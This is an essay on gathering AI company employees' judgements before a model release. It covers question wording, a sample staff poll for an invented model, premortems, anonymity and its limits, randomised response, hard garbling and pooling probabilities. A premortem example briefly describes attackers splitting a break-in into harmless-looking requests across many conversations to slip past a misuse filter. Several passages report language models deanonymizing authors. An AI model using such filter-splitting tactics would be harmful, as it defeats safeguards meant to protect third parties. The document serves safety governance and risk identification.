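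Wording can greatly affect the answers. METR asked 349 technical workers several questions about how much they gained from using AI. The median answer was a factor of 3 when the question was about speed, but between 1.4 and 2 when it was about the value of their work. Two of the questions about value drew noticeably different answers, even though METR had designed them to be nearly equivalent. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate how much time AI saves them.

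Anthropic's surveys are hard to compare for similar reasons. Its staff reported a productivity gain of 50 percent in the Claude at Work Survey, a median of twofold for Opus 4.6 and then fourfold for Mythos Preview. Better models must explain part of the rise, but the respondents and the questionnaires also differed. The Claude at Work Survey offered one answer for getting less done and several for getting more, which may have led employees to think a gain was the normal answer.

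METR's November estimate of a doubled pace had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. White (2026) wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company broadly agreed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The employees may have been closer to the truth in March than Greenblatt was, or the models that Anthropic built afterwards may explain the faster pace. The survey figure can't show which explanation is right, because it may mix four different quantities.

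### Wording questions about risk

The question "How risky is this release?" is too vague, because one employee may think of embarrassing mistakes, another of mass deaths, and a third of how much the model adds to existing dangers. A useful question names a specific event and a period, so that people can later tell whether the event happened in that time. It also states what respondents should assume about the release, such as its date, customers and safeguards.

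The company should then ask for the probability of the same event if it delayed the release by a month. An employee who answers 3 percent now and 2.9 percent with the delay thinks the danger is real but a month would hardly reduce it. One who answers 3 percent and 0.5 percent probably has a particular repair in mind. The period has to start on the release date in both cases. If it ended on a fixed calendar date, the delayed model would look safer just because it had been available for less time.

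As well as a probability, the form should ask whether the respondent would release the model, because two people who agree on a 1 percent risk may disagree about whether the benefits justify it. It should also ask what evidence would change their answer. Before the Columbia accident, that question might have brought up the pictures of the shuttle that engineers wanted and never got. An answer like "I'd want to see the safeguard tested for two days by people who didn't build it" gives the people deciding something they can do before the launch.

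Staff can also check the official account of the risk. Anthropic wrote in its public August Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An employee who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference at once. Here the public got the firmer summary, so a company should ask staff about the draft system card as well as the summary it gives decision-makers.

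Respondents should see the test results before they estimate any probabilities, but they should see the company's conclusions only afterwards. Otherwise many will start from the official figure and adjust it a little. The poll's title should be neutral for the same reason. The answer options must include very small probabilities, because a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is very different from a 0.01 percent chance. METR criticised Anthropic for offering no option lower than "below 50 percent". Few people have a feeling for such small numbers, so it helps to add that 0.01 percent means one in 10,000.

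"I don't know" should be a separate option. Without it, someone who has no idea may type 1 percent or 50 percent, and the company will count the guess as a judgement. If 400 of 600 respondents choose "I don't know", the people deciding on the release learn that most respondents can't assess the danger from the evidence they have been shown.

The company can't ask follow-up questions in an anonymous poll, so it should ask a few employees beforehand to explain each question in their own words. The form can also flag an odd answer before the respondent submits it, such as a prediction that a delay would increase the risk. When METR checked for inconsistent or impossible answers, only about a third of its respondents passed every check, though it considered just 3 percent unreliable enough to remove.

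### A model questionnaire

The form below, "Staff poll on Model X", is for an invented model whose main danger is hacking. Every question also offers "I don't know". For a model with several serious dangers, the company would repeat questions 2 and 3 for each, but should expect people to stop reading carefully after two or three repetitions.

1. For how many hours have you used Model X: none, fewer than 2, 2 to 20, or more than 20? Did you use the version planned for release, an earlier one, or both?
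2. Suppose the company releases Model X on the planned date with the planned safeguards. How likely is it that, within six months of release, someone uses it in a cyberattack that causes more than $100 million in damage? Count an attack only if outside investigators conclude that Model X made a substantial difference. Enter any percentage from 0 to 100, including fractions such as 0.02.
3. Suppose instead that the company releases Model X one month later and spends the month on further tests and stronger safeguards. How likely is the same event within six months of that later date?
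4. Would you release Model X on the planned date with the planned safeguards: yes, only with changes, or no? If only with changes, which ones?
5. What test result, repair or other evidence would change your answer to question 4?
6. Have you seen or heard anything about Model X, its tests or its safeguards that the people deciding on the release may not know? Please describe it without naming colleagues.
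7. Please read the attached risk summary and draft system card. Do they leave out, understate or overstate anything important?
8. Would a delay of one month set back a project that you work on: yes or no?

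## Using a premortem to draw out reasons

Question 6 of the form for Model X asks staff what they have seen that the deciders may not know. An employee who feels uneasy but hasn't noticed a particular fault may leave it blank. A premortem is an exercise for turning that unease into specific causes. People assume that a plan has failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein made it popular with an article for managers.

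### How to run one

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered every list. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

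An AI company could adapt this to a release as follows:

1. Give participants the release plan, the test results and a description of the safeguards.
2. Tell them that six months have passed since the launch and that the release has gone badly wrong, without saying how.
3. Have each person write down the causes alone, for up to 20 minutes.
4. Collect the causes without names.
5. Merge the duplicates and send the list back, so that people can check that their point is still there.
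6. Get a written answer to each cause from whoever is responsible for that part of the release. The answer might be a repair, a test before launch, a decision to accept the risk, or an explanation of why the cause is mistaken.

Step 4 differs from Klein's method, in which participants read out their own reasons in front of the project manager. Law Department Management Blog's *Conduct a “premortem” at the start of a major project* proposes that everyone hand in their reasons and one person read them all out. The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision-making, notes that a team can also collect reasons by survey, which is the only practical way with several hundred employees.

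The leader declares the failure certain partly for social reasons. Someone who answers "what might go wrong?" is criticising colleagues' work and may have to prove that the problem is real, as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch. In a premortem nobody has to prove this, because the leader has already said that the plan failed. *Bias Busters*, in McKinsey Quarterly, reports that the consultancy has seen team members compete to raise the most worrying problem.

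Participants write down their reasons before discussing them because the first confident speaker tends to set the subject for everyone else. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, forbids all conversation while people write. It warns that in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people dominate, and others follow them or start solving the first problem they hear. It also recommends inviting a few experienced "wild card" participants from outside the project.

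### Where the 30 percent comes from

Klein's article cites one experiment, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, it showed that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Others have repeated the figure, including EFCOG and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022).

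Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment supports a narrower claim. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Someone who would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be valuable, trivial or wrong.

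Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* provides some better evidence about quality by comparing premortems with ordinary brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method a team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan.

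The torpedo scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams had named the risks that the project's planners had missed. The premortem teams named those risks more often. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a premortem helps people find the right causes. But there were only about twenty teams, and they all studied the same project, in which something had gone wrong. To learn how many false alarms a premortem produces, researchers would also need to test it on projects that went well.

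EFCOG's figures come from real work at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. Over almost eight years, staff there identified 1,232 risks in 39 premortems, an average of 32 per session of about three hours. On projects that later compiled a full list of risks, 313 of the 425 entries (74 percent) came from the premortem. Because the premortem came first, that share includes obvious risks that any method would have found. The other 112 risks emerged only in later reviews, when staff knew more about the project and worked through it part by part. An AI company should expect similar gaps and keep its ordinary risk reviews.

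### Lower confidence and better forecasts

The premortem effect with the most experimental support is that people become less confident in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under five conditions. By Collins's account, students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) report in *Premortem* that it also lowered confidence more than a plain critique did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A company that polls its staff straight after a premortem may therefore get more pessimistic answers than one that waits until they have discussed solutions.

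Keysor and her colleagues found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who read an imaginary e-mail telling them to change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem either alone or with group discussion, and the two groups showed no significant difference in confidence. This is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to use a written form instead of a discussion, though 43 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Veinott worked on both this study and the earlier one, and Klein worked on the earlier one, so it is useful that another team has tested the effect on a larger scale.

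*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants also blamed their imagined failures more on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. An AI company might likewise collect many stories about brilliant hackers and few about a test that its own staff skipped. Asking for at least one cause that the company could have prevented might help. In any case, employees may be more willing to blame a colleague's work than their own.

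McKinsey Quarterly describes the drop in confidence as a reduction in overconfidence, but that is only true if people were too confident to begin with. If a safeguard has a 90 percent chance of holding, an engineer who lowers an estimate from 97 to 91 percent becomes more accurate, but one who lowers it from 90 to 84 percent becomes less accurate. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by comparing many forecasts with what happened. Keysor and her colleagues left forecasts to future studies. Gandhi's team had predictions about real games, but its summary of the results covers confidence, blame and corrective action, not accuracy. So there is decent evidence that premortems produce more reasons and good evidence that they lower confidence, but no good evidence yet that they make forecasts more accurate.

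Premortems may even make some forecasts worse. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain how an imagined event came about then consider it more likely, so an employee who has spent 20 minutes explaining a disaster may overestimate its probability. One remedy is to imagine errors in both directions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, uses a premortem prompt that has the model explain first why the consensus forecast turned out too high, and then why it turned out too low. Employees could similarly explain both why the safeguards failed and why they held before estimating the chance of failure. The company could also measure the effect of the exercise by having a random half of the staff give their main probability before the premortem and the other half afterwards.

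### Five causes for Model X

Suppose the company that plans to release Model X holds a premortem a few days before it sends out the poll. Among the answers are these five:

1. "Attackers cut a break-in into small steps that looked harmless, and the misuse filter let every one through."
2. "The filter reads one conversation at a time. Somebody spread the work over forty."
3. "Someone stole a security firm's login. We had switched the filter off for that account so the firm could test its clients' networks."
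4. "We changed the model in the last week and reran only half the hacking tests."
5. "We got an alert, but the monitoring team was nine days behind."

The first two answers describe the same weakness, so the organiser merges them into one entry: "The filter does not connect related requests, so an attacker can split up a break-in." The organiser keeps both original answers underneath because the second contains a technical detail that an engineer can check. A vaguer entry such as "safeguards fail" would also have covered the third answer, and the list would no longer have mentioned the stolen login, which needs a different fix. The entry records that two people raised the point, but this is weak evidence of how likely such a break-in is, since they may have heard about the weakness in the same meeting.

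The fourth and fifth causes don't need a poll. Somebody can look up which tests the company has rerun and how old the oldest unread alert is, and tell the deciders before the launch. The other two causes depend on what attackers will do, so the organiser turns them into probability questions:

- Suppose the company releases Model X on the planned date with the planned safeguards. How likely is it that, within six months of release, the company or an outside investigator confirms that someone broke into another organisation's network by splitting the work into requests that the filter let through?
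- On the same assumptions, how likely is it that, within six months of release, the company or an outside investigator confirms that someone used a stolen login to reach Model X with the filter switched off?

If the company decides to require a physical security key for every account that has no filter, the second question should include this requirement. Otherwise staff will estimate a risk that the company has already reduced.

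These questions can also expose contradictions. Suppose an employee puts the chance of a stolen login at 20 percent, and thinks that one in fifty such thefts would lead to a cyberattack causing more than $100 million in damage within the six months. That route alone gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent. If the same employee answered 0.1 percent to question 2 of the poll, which covers such an attack by any route, at least one of the figures must be wrong.

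### Familiar risks, vivid stories and late sessions

Participants may list only the dangers that the company already tracks. A prepared list of categories makes this worse, because people rarely notice what a list leaves out. *Managing Overconfidence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which researchers removed six of the twelve causes of a problem from a list and showed it to hospitality managers. The managers should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other", but they moved very little of it. A company should therefore give participants a blank page, and its deciders shouldn't assume the merged list is complete. If the first answers are too predictable, the organiser can ask again and add that the cause does not appear in the draft system card.

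A detailed story can be persuasive and still very unlikely, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a disaster requires four steps, and each has a 30 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have participants judge which failures are at all likely before suggesting changes to the plan. EFCOG's quicker method lets each person put stickers on the three risks that concern them most, but this may favor the most frightening story. Asking for probabilities is safer, but the company should still keep an unlikely cause on the list if the damage would be enormous.

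Timing is a harder problem, because some practitioners deliberately hold premortems after the decision. Koller and Lovallo write that the exercise is meant to reduce a project's risks, not to reconsider whether to do it, and that this changes people's incentives. An engineer may indeed describe a flaw more freely if doing so can't cancel a colleague's launch. But a company that wants staff to inform a release decision has to ask them before it decides. Sookocheff's *The Premortem* describes a version held when an organisation has almost reached a decision but has not formally committed to it.

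Even a well-timed premortem will probably lead to repairs more often than to a cancelled launch. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a plan about to be adopted would usually survive with some useful changes. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. The teams named about 18 reasons for failure on average, and excessive complexity was one of the main ones. Most teams found solutions, but few simplified their games. Employees at an AI company may likewise propose a dozen repairs without suggesting a delay, so the poll still needs a question about whether they would release the model.

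## Keeping answers untraceable, and what that costs

An employee who votes against releasing Model X may be opposing a friend's project or the chief executive's plans. Anonymity should make that safe, but a survey that a company calls anonymous may only leave names out of the published results, while the survey software still stores enough to work out who gave which answer.

### How a company could trace an answer

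The login is the most obvious weakness. If staff open the form through single sign-on, which lets them use one company account for every internal tool, the survey software receives their identity before they answer anything. A personal link in an invitation e-mail has the same effect. One warning sign employees can spot themselves is a reminder sent only to people who haven't answered, which means somebody has a list of those who have.

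The time a response was submitted can identify who sent it, even if the survey has no login. Suppose the company's network logs show that one employee visited the survey site at 11:42 p.m., and the results include a form that arrived at 11:51. Anyone with both records can match the form to the employee.

Questions about a respondent's job make them even easier to identify. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. The form for Model X asks how long people have used the model, which version they used, and whether a delay would hurt their project. Excluding "I don't know", those answers sort staff into 20 groups. In a company of 1,000, that is 50 people per group on average, but perhaps only two people have used both versions for more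 than 20 hours and have a project that a delay would hurt. If the form also asked which of 40 teams they belong to, there would be 800 possible groups for 1,000 people.

Written comments are the part of a poll most likely to reveal who wrote them. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they used AI, and Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists using an AI agent with web search. As far as the researchers could tell from checking by hand, the agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and misidentified two. In their tests on other profiles, each search cost between one and four dollars. Identifying someone inside a company would be easier because there would be a thousand candidates instead of every scientist in the world.

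Language models can also identify people by how they write. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55 percent of some 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names. AI companies hire many people from machine learning. The model did better with reviewers whose other writing was more familiar to it, naming none of those it rated as unfamiliar and 76 percent of those it rated most familiar.

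Fable 5.2 identified the author of 14 percent of stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000, so a two-line poll comment is much harder to trace than a page of text. But an employer could make the search easier by giving the model a staff list and years of internal messages. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested a narrower search, limited to experts in closely related fields, and found that models picked the right author 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for human researchers.

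A manager who wants to retaliate needs to identify only the author of one irritating comment. A wrong guess would also do harm, because the manager would punish a colleague who didn't write it.

### Hosts, tokens and group sizes

Using an outside host keeps the company's own software out of the process. AIWI's survey of AI workers runs on LimeSurvey, a separate survey service, and AIWI asks people to answer on their own device and a private network. It doesn't record network addresses, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. However, it advertises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it will detect impostors partly by monitoring "metadata on survey completion". These may be different kinds of data, but a nervous respondent could reasonably ask whether they are.

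AIWI needs such checks because it has no staff list. A company has one, so it can use one-use access tokens, random codes that each open the form once. For example, the organiser prints 1,000 codes, seals them in identical envelopes and lets each employee draw one from a box, so no list connects codes to names. The host rejects used codes, so nobody can vote twice.

Remote staff make this harder. If the company e-mails the codes, it can keep a record of who got which, and the host can see which code was used for each answer. Neither can identify a respondent alone, but they could by combining their records, so the poll is confidential, not anonymous. Blind signatures, a stricter method from cryptography, let a company certify that a code belongs to an employee without seeing the code.

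Tokens can also replace questions about people's jobs if the organiser prints one batch for testers and another for everyone else. The company can then report the testers' answers separately and calculate a response rate for each group. Reminders have to go to everyone, though, including people who have already answered. The host should also delete submission times and shuffle the answers before handing them over.

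The company then needs a minimum group size for any breakdown, such as ten respondents. The minimum also has to apply to groups whose results readers can work out by subtraction. For example, if the company reports that 9 of 60 safeguards staff would stop the release, including 5 of the 55 who don't work on biological risks, readers can calculate that 4 of the 5 biology specialists would stop it. A unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, even in a large group. If all 12 testers vote against the release, the company could report "more than 80 percent" instead.

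A minimum group size for reporting results can hide the most valuable warnings, because the people who know most about a danger may all belong to one small team. Combining the biology specialists' answers with those of other safeguards staff would protect their anonymity, but the people deciding on the release might see, for example, that 9 of 60 staff objected without learning that the 9 included nearly the whole biology team.

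Comments present a similar choice. The host can paraphrase them to make them harder to trace. Desai and colleagues tested this by having a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. For one set of private peer reviews, the share of authors that two models could name fell from about 41 percent to 15 percent. For research papers, one model's success fell only from 35 to 31 percent, probably because the subject still identified the authors. If only three people know that a customer's account has no misuse filter, a comment about it must have come from one of them, however it is worded. The host could make the comment vaguer, but then an engineer couldn't check it.

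Staff who write comments are probably the best judges of whether their words could identify them, so the form could let them choose whether a comment goes to the company as written, goes to the company as a paraphrase, or goes only to a named outsider. They should be careful about how they disguise their style, because pasting a draft into the company's internal assistant may leave the original in its logs.

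### Whether anonymity changes the answers

These precautions are worth the trouble only if they change people's answers. People certainly hide things in surveys. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared people's answers with records of what they did. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85 percent of those that evaded tax denied it.

Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish fear of material consequences, worry about what others think, and the wish to think well of oneself. Anonymity can help with the first two, but it can't help an engineer who would rather not admit, even privately, that the safeguard she built is weak. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people substantially under-reported both gay identity and anti-gay views even when their answers were anonymous and very private.

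There is little evidence on the effect of promising anonymity. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when promised anonymity, but an experiment with economic games found no significant effect. They also warn that too emphatic a promise can backfire by suggesting that the question is dangerous. It is probably better to state who can see the answers in one plain sentence than to reassure staff at length.

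Anonymity may not raise the response rate much either. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* notes that earlier health studies found only small, non-significant differences in response rates when researchers could identify respondents. This is weak evidence about a staff poll, because health researchers can't fire respondents, and people who reply may still answer less candidly when they can be identified.

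Anonymity can also make people careless. According to the British Psychological Society, Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and others cautioned in "Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports" (2012) that a guarantee of anonymity might encourage half-hearted answers, particularly from students who fill in questionnaires to meet course requirements. AI company staff have more reason to care about a question on their own product, but someone who will never have to defend an estimate of 3 percent may still spend less time on it.

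Most of this research is about embarrassing habits that people reveal to strangers, whereas employees judging a release have to worry about their employer's reaction. A company can learn how much this worry affects its own staff by comparing signed and unsigned answers.

### Randomised response

Some survey methods protect respondents even if someone steals their answers along with their names. In randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, chance determines whether a person answers the question truthfully.

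Suppose a company asks 200 employees, "Would you stop the release of Model X?" Each privately draws a random number. With probability 0.2 the employee must answer "yes", whatever they think, and otherwise they answer truthfully. If p is the share who really would stop the release, the expected share of "yes" answers is

0.2 + 0.8p.

If 36 percent say "yes", the company can estimate p as (0.36 − 0.2)/0.8, or 20 percent. It learns this without knowing which of the "yes" answers are real.

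The protection costs precision. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 200) / 0.8,

or about 4.2 percentage points. With a direct question it would be 2.8 points. To get the same precision from randomised response, the company would need answers from 450 people instead of 200.

It also protects people only partly. Everyone who would stop the release says "yes" whether or not that answer is compulsory, so real objectors make up 20 of the 36 percent who answer "yes". A manager who sees somebody's "yes" can therefore infer a 56 percent chance that the person objects. Raising the probability of a compulsory "yes" protects people better but makes the estimate worse, as the table shows for a true share of 20 percent.

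| Chance of a compulsory "yes" | Standard error with 200 people | Standard error with 16 people | Chance that a "yes" is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct question) | 2.8 points | 10 points | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 points | 15 points | 56% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 points | 24 points | 33% |

With 16 people, as in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, an estimate of 20 percent could mean anything from no objectors to nearly half the staff objecting. So the method suits a large company poll but is useless for a small team, where people are easiest to identify.

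The calculation also assumes that people answer as the random number requires, and many dislike saying "yes" when it isn't true. If half of those who drew a compulsory "yes" answered "no" instead, only 26 percent would say "yes" and the estimate would fall from 20 to 7.5 percent. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried randomised response in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and concluded that respondents were unable or unwilling to use it properly.

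Estimates from randomised answers have also compared poorly with what people actually did. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that could make this comparison, including experiments by Höglinger and Jann on cheating in dice games. Some estimates were far too low, some were too high, and the method can even produce a negative share of cheats. In one set of experiments, more than 79 percent of respondents said they had completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23 percent trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous.

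### Hard garbling in Bangladeshi factories

Chassang and Zehnder (2024) argue on theoretical grounds, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, that randomised response might fail at work because respondents still control their answers. A frightened employee can say "no" whatever number comes up, and if all frightened employees do so, only people who mean "yes" will say it. In theory, then, the method is no better than asking directly, although in their laboratory experiments it worked better than the theory predicts.

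In hard garbling, the computer does the randomizing instead. Employees answer normally, and the software records every "yes" as "yes" but also changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Anyone recorded as a "yes" can claim that the computer changed their answer.

The main field test took place in 2021 at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with about 26,000 workers, whose senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Interviewers asked some workers directly whether their supervisor had threatened or harassed them in the past year. They told others that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". Interviewers also made additional friendly conversation with some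 groups to build trust, and some groups did not have to name their supervisor or team.

The increases below are estimates of real answers, after correction for the automatic ones.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

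Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled with the technical guarantee, though all the workers had been promised confidentiality. This is the best evidence so far that employees who fear a superior hold back in ordinary confidential surveys, and that a technical guarantee can persuade some of them to speak.

Leaving out questions about the supervisor and team had a less certain effect. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, a draft of the study, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) wrote that it nearly quadrupled reports of physical harassment. In their 2023 VoxDev article, *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment*, they described the effect on reports of physical harassment as only marginally significant and found no detectable effect for the other two types. The effect of garbling was more consistent. In *Hard garbling methods for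 monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report finding it again in a community survey and a pilot experiment.

Nobody had independent records of the harassment, so some of the extra reports could be false. Workers might have misunderstood the system or used it to hurt a supervisor they disliked. In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, false accusations biased the results slightly but persistently. The workers in the garbled groups had also heard stronger general assurances about security, which might have encouraged them to report even without the lottery.

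Boudreau and colleagues planned a new trial with 5,377 workers to address these doubts. Everyone would hear assurances that were as similar as possible. Interviewers would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, so that the researchers could compare the answers with newspaper reports. The software would record an automatic "yes" for 20 percent of workers in one group and only 1 percent in another. If 1 percent worked just as well, companies could use it and lose almost no precision, but they should hesitate to do so. If a fifth of the staff really mean "yes", 96 percent of the "yes" answers recorded under the 1 percent rate are genuine, so people would be speaking up because of a protection that hardly exists.

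Hard garbling gives an AI company a more precise estimate than randomised response, because the software can fix the number of automatic answers. Suppose it picks exactly 40 of 200 employees by lottery and records "yes" for them. If the poll records 72 "yes" answers in total, then 32 of the other 160 employees said "yes", which is 20 percent. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for randomised response.

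But hard garbling works only for yes-or-no questions, and it is bad at finding rare knowledge. Suppose the company asks 1,000 employees whether they know of a hidden flaw, and five do. The software adds about 200 false alarms, and nobody can usefully question an employee about a flaw if the "yes" came from a lottery. Hard garbling would suit question 4 of the Model X form if the answers were reduced to "yes" or "no", but it would make question 6 useless. According to VoxDev, the researchers similarly warn that a garbled report might justify sending a manager to a training seminar, but that firing one would need further investigation.

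The garment workers also had more to fear than most AI engineers do, and may have been more willing to trust a researcher's system. Engineers would ask who runs the software and whether it stores the original answer before changing it. An outside host that publishes its code could answer both questions, but a company can probably get most of the benefit more simply by using access tokens and a short form.

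### The case for signing your name

Some people object to anonymity even when answers can't be traced. They argue that a release decision should rest on claims that somebody can question. An engineer who writes under her own name that the hacking tests were inadequate has to say which tests, and may learn that a colleague reran them last night. An anonymous author can spread the same mistake through the whole poll, or exaggerate, without having to answer for it. And if the company collects disagreement through a secret form, employees may conclude that open disagreement is dangerous and stop arguing in meetings, where colleagues could correct them or change their own minds.

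An Anthropic employee described this kind of open culture in an online discussion of the company's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. The employee wrote that in practice they would post a concern in an internal chat channel, usually one that everyone could read. Colleagues occasionally did this just to check something, and the employee was very confident that more serious reports would be welcome too. The employee also felt comfortable criticising the company's top leaders directly.

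If everybody at a company felt that way, an anonymous poll would add little more than a count of opinions. But someone willing to discuss their employer's culture in public is probably more comfortable speaking up than the average colleague. Such a culture can also change quickly, as the three dismissed safety employees say it did at OpenAI in October, so it makes sense to introduce an anonymous poll while relations are still good.

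The objection also applies much more to some answers than to others. It is strongest when a claim rests on one person's word, such as "the head of testing doesn't believe his own report". Many factual claims are usable without a named source if somebody can check them in the company's records. Votes don't need cross-examination, and a probability is useful as part of a distribution even if the person who gave it never explains it.

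For those cases, the company can use two-way anonymous messaging. Anthropic's reporting line already works this way, according to the same employee. It runs on an outside platform that people can reach from a private device, and anyone who files a report gets a random password for logging in later to read questions and reply. A poll could attach a mailbox like this to every comment, so that an official could ask which account has no filter or which colleague could confirm it. Since a release decision may be days away, the company should tell people on the form how long to keep checking for messages.

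Each reply adds detail and gives a language model more text to analyze, so a long exchange can identify its author. The Anthropic employee conceded that when only one person could have made a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate. It also matters who reads the messages. At the time, staff who didn't trust the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board, but the director handling such reports was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. When another participant pointed this out, the employee offered to suggest adding a different board member.

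### When to promise confidentiality instead

A confidential poll is better than an anonymous one when the group is so small that people could guess who gave each answer. If three people tested whether Model X could help someone make a biological weapon, the company shouldn't promise them anonymity, because any detailed answer would reveal who wrote it to the other two and probably to their manager. An outsider could instead interview all three and pass on what they said without names, and the testers would at least know what protection they were getting.

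Having an outside organiser hold the names is also better when answers need clarification, as some did in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6. The organiser could follow up with every respondent and give the company only the corrected results. The organiser could also check a respondent's claim to have spent 20 hours with the model, and see over several releases whose estimates prove accurate.

The protection then depends on whoever holds the names, so nobody who works for the people making the release decision should hold them. Before the poll opens, the organiser should tell staff in writing who can see the names, in what circumstances it would reveal them, and when it will delete them. It should also tell them that a court could order it to hand the names over. That is a realistic possibility for a company facing lawsuits about its releases, which is a reason to delete the names as soon as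 the follow-up questions are finished.

A company can use both methods for the same release. For Model X, everyone could vote and give probabilities anonymously, without naming their team. A separate form, with no technical link to the votes, could then ask staff what they know that the people deciding on the release may not, and let each person answer through an anonymous mailbox or in a confidential conversation. The company could not see whether the people who reported the worst problems also voted against the release. It could recover some of that information by adding a yes-or-no question to the voting form about whether the person had seen a serious problem.

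## Running the rounds and combining the answers

The organiser has to summarise dozens or hundreds of probabilities so that the deciders can understand them in a few minutes. The organiser can summarise the answers as they stand, or first show respondents what their colleagues wrote and let them answer again. A second round spreads useful facts, but it also shows people the majority view, and some may change their answers to conform.

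### Forty answers and three averages

Suppose 40 employees answer question 2 of the Model X form, about the chance that someone uses the model in a cyberattack causing more than $100 million in damage. Thirty say 1 percent, six say 5 percent and four say 40 percent. Three common ways of pooling these answers into one figure give very different results.

The median is the middle answer when they are all sorted from lowest to highest. With 40 answers, it is halfway between the 20th and the 21st. Both are 1 percent, so the median is 1 percent.

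The mean is the sum divided by the number of respondents:

(30 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 40) / 40 = 220 / 40 = 5.5 percent.

The third method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 1 percent gives odds of 1/99, 5 percent gives 5/95 and 40 percent gives 40/60. The organiser multiplies all 40 odds together and takes the 40th root, which is their geometric mean:

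(1/99)^(30/40) × (5/95)^(6/40) × (40/60)^(4/40) ≈ 0.0197.

Dividing 0.0197 by 1.0197 turns the odds back into a probability of about 1.9 percent.

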